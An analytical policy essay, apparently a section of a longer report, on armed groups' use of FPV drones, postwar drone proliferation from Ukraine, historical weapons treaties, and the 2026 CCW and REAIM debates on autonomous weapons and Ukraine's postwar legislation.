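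Hezbollah, the Iran-backed group in Lebanon, used a few FPV drones in its 2023–24 war with Israel. Fibre-optic versions appeared in southern Lebanon soon after fighting resumed on 2 March 2026, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Gulf News' *From commercial parts to battlefield edge* reports that some cost only $300 to $400, and that Israeli researchers think Hezbollah learned from the war in Ukraine. The Insider counts 33 incidents with Israeli military casualties there between March and July, more than half of which involved FPV drones. It also cites estimates that the drones cut Israel's offensive capabilities by up to 80 per cent. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with ISW's *Hezbollah's FPV Drones Pose an Acute Challenge to Israel* (2026), which judged in August that the threat remained limited, though likely to return in later campaigns.

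### Remote control, not autonomy

In all these cases the evidence points to drones that people fly. A pilot steers a fibre-optic drone until impact, so these drones are close to the opposite of autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Press reports called them a swarm, but Lyammouri and Milnes note that the attack does not meet definitions that require drones to be autonomous and communicate with each other in flight. DroneSec's *Global Drone Threat Report 2026* (2026) records AI-assisted targeting in some FPV systems but does not show that armed groups have used it.

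These armed groups have had little need for autonomy. Jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia towards it, but Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment against these groups in only 10 of the 245 incidents (4 per cent). That may change as governments buy jammers. The groups would probably turn first to optical fibre, which is cheap and already familiar, and to terminal guidance if they ran short of good pilots. Terminal guidance would also worry police because soldiers can learn to use it within a day. Investigators should therefore check wrecks for guidance computers as well as explosives.

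Researchers disagree about where governments should intervene. Ginn and Goodwin, who consulted Ukrainian drone pilots, consider skilled people most important, including the engineers and workshop staff who support each pilot. Latin American security officials told Ellis that knowing how to arm a commercial drone is no longer specialised and cannot be contained. CSIS would target drone supplies, because criminal groups have no factories of their own.

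Whether it is better to target experts or drone deliveries probably depends on the group. Dropping a grenade from a commercial drone takes skills that anyone can learn online, so police can do little by watching experts. Hitting a moving vehicle with an FPV drone takes practice, and arresting one good instructor could set a new group back by months. For experienced groups in the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes think the number of drones, more than skill, now limits the damage. Interrupting deliveries would do more there than arresting instructors.

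### Surplus drones and idle factories

When the fighting stops, Ukraine and Russia will both have weapons they no longer need. *Crime and Peace* (2025), by the organised-crime research group GI-TOC, found no organised leakage of weapons from Ukraine by spring 2025. It predicts that smugglers will acquire stocks in the confusion after martial law ends and hold them until police attention fades. Smaller loads would then go overland to Europe, and larger ones by ship to Turkey, North Africa and the Middle East.

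Serial numbers help the police find where a weapon left government control, but they do not stop it from leaving, and how well a register works depends on the state that keeps it. The US Department of Defense (2009) reported that American officers had registered 152,917 donated and purchased weapons in Afghanistan by 2009. SIGAR, the American watchdog for reconstruction in Afghanistan, later counted more than 747,000 weapons and auxiliary items supplied to the country's forces. After those forces collapsed in 2021, Dawn reported that Taliban representatives had admitted that at least half of the equipment left behind was unaccounted for.

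Drones are harder to trace than rifles because most destroy themselves. Ginn and Goodwin explain that investigators can use serial numbers, location data and the drone's internal software, but that damage, encryption or deliberate erasure often makes these unusable. Encryption that stops Russian engineers from copying a drone will also stop a Colombian detective from reading its data. Manufacturers could solve most of this problem by marking several parts with a plain number and keeping the sales records. Marking costs little, and inspectors could open a random sample of crates to check that the drones inside match the records.

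Drone factories are a larger problem than leftover weapons. If Ukraine's peacetime army bought 200,000 FPV drones a year for training, that would be less than 5 per cent of the country's 2025 output. At $500 each, they would cost $100 million. The order could keep a few production lines and their engineers at work, but most companies would have to make something else, find foreign customers or close. The state should watch closures especially carefully, because a bankrupt firm may sell its machines, unfinished drones and design files to whoever pays first.

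### Software that expires

Unrecovered Stingers became less dangerous as they aged. A manufacturer could build a similar limit into guidance software, so that it stops working after a set date unless the army renews it. A six-month limit would rarely matter on a busy front. If an army holds 300,000 drones and uses 200,000 a month, the average drone waits a month and a half before use. Once the fighting stops, drones stay in storage, and all their guidance software would lapse within six months unless officials renewed it.

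Expiry could leave a brigade that was cut off from supplies fighting with drones whose guidance had lapsed, and an enemy who broke into the renewal system could disable thousands at once. Soldiers who expected either would look for ways to remove the limit. The army could reduce these risks by letting brigades renew their own stock offline and by giving reserves a longer period. A drone with expired guidance should still fly under manual control, which would protect the crew but also leave a thief with a usable weapon. Expiry can therefore slow the spread of guidance and target selection, but not of drones. If stolen modules still worked long after their expiry date, the army would know that somebody had removed the limit.

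### Work for trained pilots

Ukrainian officials expect 4 to 5 million veterans, and one official estimate is almost 9 million. In an August 2024 survey that GI-TOC cites, only 13 per cent of veterans reported no obstacles to finding work. Most veterans will never commit a crime, but an armed group needs to recruit very few. If Ukraine had 100,000 trained drone operators and one in 1,000 sold those skills to criminals, criminals would gain 100 instructors. The Zetas, a Mexican criminal group, began with US-trained special forces soldiers.

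Jobs are probably the best protection, because they also help the many veterans who pose no risk. Former pilots could inspect power lines, survey minefields or train allied armies. GI-TOC also recommends private military companies, which Ukraine is moving to legalise, as a "useful container" for veterans who want to keep fighting. That is riskier because such companies sell military skills, often in unstable countries, so the government would have to license their contracts as carefully as it licenses weapons.

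Most foreign volunteers will go home, where Ukrainian job schemes will not be available to them. Ukraine could record who completed advanced drone courses and, when it has evidence that one of them has a criminal connection, warn that person's home country. Sending every name to the home countries would be unfair to people who broke no law, and dangerous for volunteers from countries friendly to Russia.

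Russia poses a greater risk, and one that Ukraine cannot manage. GI-TOC reports that Russia recruited more than 100,000 people with criminal records, and that returning veterans had committed almost 500 brutal crimes by spring 2025. Since Western police can expect little help from Moscow, GI-TOC proposes an early-warning system to track which weapons appear on illegal markets, how they get there and what they sell for. A sudden fall in price would be one of the first signs of a large leak. The system would have to run for years, because smugglers who wait for police to lose interest will leave little trace in the first months of peace.

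## Turning wartime practice into postwar rules

A warning system that runs for years after a war needs rules that last as long, and limits on the weapons themselves need them too. States have often tried to limit weapons that a war had just proved useful. Their attempts with sea mines, gas, submarines and anti-personnel mines had very different results. Much depended on how useful the weapon remained under the rule, whether others could detect a breach, and what the leading users stood to gain.

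### Sea mines and the one-hour limit

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off Port Arthur. The Russian battleship *Petropavlovsk* hit one in April 1904 and sank with Admiral Stepan Makarov aboard, and Japan lost two battleships to mines on a single day in May. Many mines broke loose and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people on coastal ships, fishing boats and junks, although China had been neutral.

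The conference adopted Convention VIII, which allows a navy to lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. States must also warn shipping about minefields as soon as military needs permit, and remove their mines after the war.

This was an early treaty limit on a weapon that attacks without a person's decision, and it restricted how long the weapon could stay active rather than banning it. Naval powers gave up little. A fleeing ship could still drop mines in front of its pursuer, because those mines only need to work for minutes, while a mine that drifts for a year endangers every ship, including those of the navy that laid it. Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet, wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether, while Germany resisted limits on where navies could lay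 mines.

The compromise left large gaps. The convention forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, but a navy can nearly always claim another purpose. It applies only if every state in the war has joined, and Russia never did. The two sides laid more than 200,000 mines in the First World War. By 1939 Germany had magnetic mines, which the convention did not literally cover because its text refers to "contact" mines. But the convention is still in force, and the International Court of Justice drew on its principles in 1986 when it ruled that the United States should have warned shipping about mines in Nicaraguan waters.

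### Gas and submarines

The great powers had restricted gas before anyone used it on a large scale. A declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, and by 1918 all the main armies were firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million more, but masks made it less effective, the wind could blow it back, and it never decided the war.

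The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production, and provided for no inspections. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to retaliate, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Germany and Britain held large stocks throughout the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably did more to restrain them than the treaty. States did not ban possession or set up an inspectorate until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

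The rule for submarines failed much faster. The 1930 London Naval Treaty, and a 1936 protocol that repeated its wording, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats in the open sea did not count as safe. But a submarine has no room for passengers, and a single gun can sink it on the surface. Germany accepted the rule in 1936, but on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. Its commander said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser.

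The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

These violations were easy to detect because there were survivors and missing ships. The rule failed because it required submarines to give up concealment, their main advantage. Geneva Call's advice that an autonomous drone should turn back or shut down when it loses its link has the same weakness. A limit on how long the drone may search is closer to the one-hour rule.

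### Anti-personnel mines and Ukraine's suspension

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they finished the text in under a year. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines "under any circumstances". More than 160 states joined, but Russia, the United States, China and India did not. The ban still influenced some states that did not join, and the United States almost entirely stopped using such mines after 1991.

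Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in 2005. Russia has laid mines across much of the territory it invaded, and an army short of soldiers has good reason to want a cheap obstacle that slows infantry. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines whose batteries run down within two weeks. On 29 June 2025 Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the convention, but in July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation.

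The distinction between withdrawal and suspension matters because Article 20 of the convention allows a member to withdraw with six months' notice, but a member that is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were at peace and withdrew under this article between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not leave that way while at war, and the convention has no provision for suspension.

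Ukraine's best argument comes from general treaty law, which lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A full-scale invasion by a much larger neighbour that is free to use the same weapon is a fundamental change, but the drafters foresaw war, which is why Article 20 delays withdrawal. A ban on a weapon of war would also mean little if members could suspend it once they were fighting. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote in 2011 that a state defending itself may suspend treaties incompatible with its defence, but not treaties designed to apply in armed conflict.

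Several members objected to the suspension, and they have the stronger legal case. But they have no court ruling to enforce it, and few of Ukraine's supporters would cut off aid over it. Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should expect the same pressure. They could reduce it by permitting the uses a defender most needs, such as interceptors, and by stating whether a member at war may suspend anything else.

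| Weapon and rule | Military value given up | Could others detect a breach? | Interests of leading users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mines, 1907 | Little | Often, when mines drifted | Had their own shipping to protect | Narrow rule, still in force |
| Gas, 1925 | Moderate | Use yes, stocks no | Feared retaliation | Mostly held between strong powers |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | The main advantage | Yes | Wanted to cut off enemy trade | Broken on Britain's first day of war |
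| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Little in peace, much under invasion | Use yes, but often not who laid them | Stayed outside | Wide membership, with exits as danger grew |

It is hard to detect whether a drone chose its own target. Gas and landmines leave physical evidence, such as burns on victims or mines in a field, but a drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreck as one whose pilot chose it. In Zaporizhzhia, the clearest evidence was code on an unencrypted computer, and an army can easily avoid leaving such evidence behind. Outsiders could verify a limit on autonomous target selection only if armies kept records and allowed someone to inspect them.

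### Can practice make the norm first?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, scholars of international relations, argue that armies may set norms through practice before diplomats agree on rules. Their 2018 paper, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, describes how developing, testing and using weapons can create standards of what seems appropriate without a treaty or public debate. Their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, uses air defence as its main example. For decades, crews have supervised systems that track and engage targets faster than a person can check them, and armies have come to accept this limited supervision as human control.

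Ukraine's war could have the same effect on a larger scale. If pilots lock a drone onto a vehicle and then lose the link thousands of times a month, allied officers who study or buy these drones may come to see this as the normal amount of human control. Foreign armies can also adopt the pass mark from a ministry trial as their standard just because no other army has a better one.

Bode and Huelss's argument is persuasive about habits, but it does not predict which habits will become norms. Every major army used gas in 1918, yet states banned it seven years later. Unrestricted submarine warfare was equally common in the Second World War, and it left the 1936 rule against it formally in force but badly weakened. Their account still needs to explain why gas met with revulsion and unrestricted submarine warfare with acceptance.

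Practice alone also does not create customary law. States must act in the belief that the law allows or demands what they do, and a secret strike is no evidence of that belief. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception. Ukrainian officials who insist that a person always makes the last decision therefore support a norm of human control, even if some units ignore it. Openly boasting about drones that choose their own targets weakens that norm, especially if no ally protests. What governments say about such strikes is better evidence of a changing norm than the number of strikes.

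### The text of 4 September 2026

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The last session ran into the early hours of 5 September, after the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested that delegates "stop the clock".

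The most useful result is a shared description of the weapons. The December draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Before the final version was adopted, in den Bosch explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It would therefore probably cover a drone that can work with or without a pilot, even if its maker sold it mainly for piloted use. This wording should stay useful longer than the 1907 reference to contact mines.

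In den Bosch also distinguished between orders according to who selects the targets. A drone sent against a particular enemy formation that soldiers have identified appears not to count as an autonomous weapon, because the soldiers have determined the group of targets themselves, but a drone that is given a class of targets and decides which objects to attack does count. By that test, a drone sent to a petrol station to find propane tanks is an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the station.

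The text on human control is weaker. In 2025 the group was still debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Delegates describing the adopted report used the plainer phrase "control and human judgment", which people must exercise to ensure that attacks comply with the law. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads these words as neither adding to existing law nor requiring constant direct control, and that the report should not become a step towards a treaty.

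Earlier drafts were more specific. The ICRC (2026) praised a July draft that would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and that gave practical guidance on human control. This guidance included oversight by a "responsible chain of command", according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others then insisted on cuts. The final text no longer refers to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

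Two of the losses concern problems that Ukraine already has. One is traceability, which would help an investigator find out which software version chose a target. The other is legal review of weapons after modification, which matters a great deal when makers retrain their models every few weeks. Ireland regretted that the group had dropped these reviews. The American delegation said the group had run out of time to agree when and how to review modifications. Ukraine's own ministry can require version records and repeat reviews without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

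### Two more years of talks

The experts' report went to a preparatory meeting in September, where states said what they wanted next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that debate, shows that their positions were far apart.

Russia maintained that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, and saw no convincing argument for new limits. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia could call the choice of a petrol station sufficient control, and nobody could point to a rule it had broken.

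The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal duties, and that any instrument draw on these accounts. Such exchanges could produce useful detail about testing and training. They would also give the most influence to states that already have the weapons, which is close to the process Bode and Huelss describe.

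Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. Brazil called for a binding new protocol to the CCW, and Norway proposed combining prohibitions with practical guidelines. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, or about 55 per cent. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block negotiations. China supported continued rule-making within the CCW, while India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

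The ICRC, which has no vote, made the most precise proposal. In August, it repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A petrol station or bridge can become a lawful target through its use or location. Software would struggle to judge this, so under the proposed rule only a person could select such a target. In September, the ICRC's representative told delegates that the experts' old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was a treaty.

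Ukraine did not speak in this debate, so its position has to be inferred from what officials say at home, where they promise human decisions and also call for drones that find their own targets. By staying silent, Ukraine kept its options open, but the defending country with the most experience of these weapons did not explain which limits a defender could accept. If Ukraine proposed exempting interceptors while restricting attacks on people, other states would find it hard to dismiss the proposal as naive.

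In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that the committee's earlier resolutions won 161 votes in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2025 text only asked the experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", so support has since grown slightly even though the demand is stronger. The resolution does not bind the CCW, and supporting negotiations on an instrument does not necessarily mean supporting a binding one.

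Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the CCW's Review Conference, had proposed 15 negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, agreed to less than either proposal. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that members promised further discussions to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted a treaty, which Russia, the United States and Israel opposed.

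Procedure took up much of the time. In September, Russia had accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental groups made no accusations against member states, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. In November, Russian objections to the rules forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

The result keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, which supporters of the CCW consider its main strength. Singapore argued in September that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. The experience of the Ottawa Convention suggests that Singapore's view is too pessimistic about peacetime but about right for a war with a state outside the treaty. If the two years produce nothing, the states that want a ban could again negotiate outside the CCW. Their treaty could bind many of the countries that buy Ukrainian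 drones, though it would not stop Russia from using its own.

### Summits without binding rules

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military AI beyond weapons and include companies. The summits met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, and the next is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The organisers did not invite Russia, which calls the process "destructive".

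REAIM's declarations are not binding, and support for them has fallen. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul document, but at A Coruña only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and the United States and China did not. Because the process is voluntary, it cannot restrain leading users of military AI that decline to join. It can still help willing states agree on how to test targeting software or what records to keep, because opponents cannot veto the work. The companies that write the software also attend, and they may adopt a common format for test reports more readily than governments adopt a treaty.

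Most states also want a new UN forum on military AI in general. They held a first informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, but the United States did not attend. Russia attended and suggested using the UN Disarmament Commission. That body also works by consensus, and American objections had already kept it from meeting formally that year.

### When martial law ends

Ukraine's parliament can act without international agreement in Geneva. Martial law expires unless parliament renews it, usually for 90 days at a time. Many wartime arrangements depend on martial law, but some of the most sensitive ones do not.

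| Arrangement | Basis | When martial law ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime limits on privacy | Presidential decree of February 2022 | Lapse |
| Simplified defence purchases | Cabinet Resolution No. 1275 (2022) | Lapse, because the resolution is for the period of martial law |
| Fast-track arms exports | Cabinet Resolution No. 875 (2026) | Lapse six months later |
| Company access to combat data | Cabinet Resolution No. 310 (2026) | Continues unless the Cabinet ends it or its terms set a date |
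| Police powers over face images | Amendments to ordinary law (2022) | Continue until parliament changes them |
| Human approval of attacks | Reported ministry policy | Depends on the minister |

The rules that let the army buy quickly lapse when martial law ends, while powers to use facial recognition on citizens remain. The reported ban on fully autonomous attacks could survive or vanish without parliament noticing. A peacetime ministry would also lose much of its reason to control drones tightly in populated areas, or to loosen that control near the front, since there would be no front. But it would still be training units and writing plans for the next invasion.

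Parliament would need to pass new laws to make human approval a legal duty, give inspectors outside the ministry access to weapons records, and require officials to assess the risk of abuse before an export. It has little time to do this after the war. If martial law lapsed at the end of a 90-day term, the export fast track would expire six months later, so parliament would have about nine months from the last renewal of martial law. By comparison, the personal data bill was still unfinished 19 months after its first reading.

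Elections will shorten the time further, because members of parliament will have to campaign once martial law ends. Ukrainian law bars elections during martial law, so the parliament elected in 2019 is still sitting although its five-year term ran out in 2024. Critics could fairly object that a parliament so long past its term, debating secret weapons during a war, should not settle these questions for a generation. Parliament could instead pass laws that take effect when martial law ends and require the next parliament to vote on them again within a year.

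A law on autonomy could adopt the Geneva description, exempt interceptors in closed airspace, require a named commander's approval for ground attacks, and bar using software to select people as targets. Parliament should also decide now which rules it would relax in another invasion. For example, it could allow wider searches outside towns by recorded vote, for 90 days at a time. An army that knows the emergency rule in advance has less reason to abandon the ordinary one, as Ukraine did with its rule on mines.

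Postwar rules also need to settle liability. In March 2022 parliament gave commanders and soldiers "combat immunity" for losses and other results of using force against the invader, if they could not have foreseen them with reasonable care. This is sensible for an artillery officer under fire, but it is less clear how it applies to an official who approved software with a known error rate and so could expect some wrongful strikes. Parliament could specify that immunity does not cover people who ignored test results or skipped a required test.

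Combat footage will remain useful long after the fighting ends. Police forces and border agencies will want models that recognise people moving across open ground, and companies will want to keep their access to the footage. If parliament wants to limit its use to defence and war crimes investigations, it will have to do so before any civilian agency builds a system with it.

The most urgent decision is whether to order brigades to preserve flight logs, approvals and every software version used in combat. The order would cost little, but it would have to reach them before the ceasefire, because units will disband within weeks of demobilisation and soldiers will wipe laptops, return tablets and go home. By contrast, Parliament can postpone a rule on exports by a year and still write a good one.
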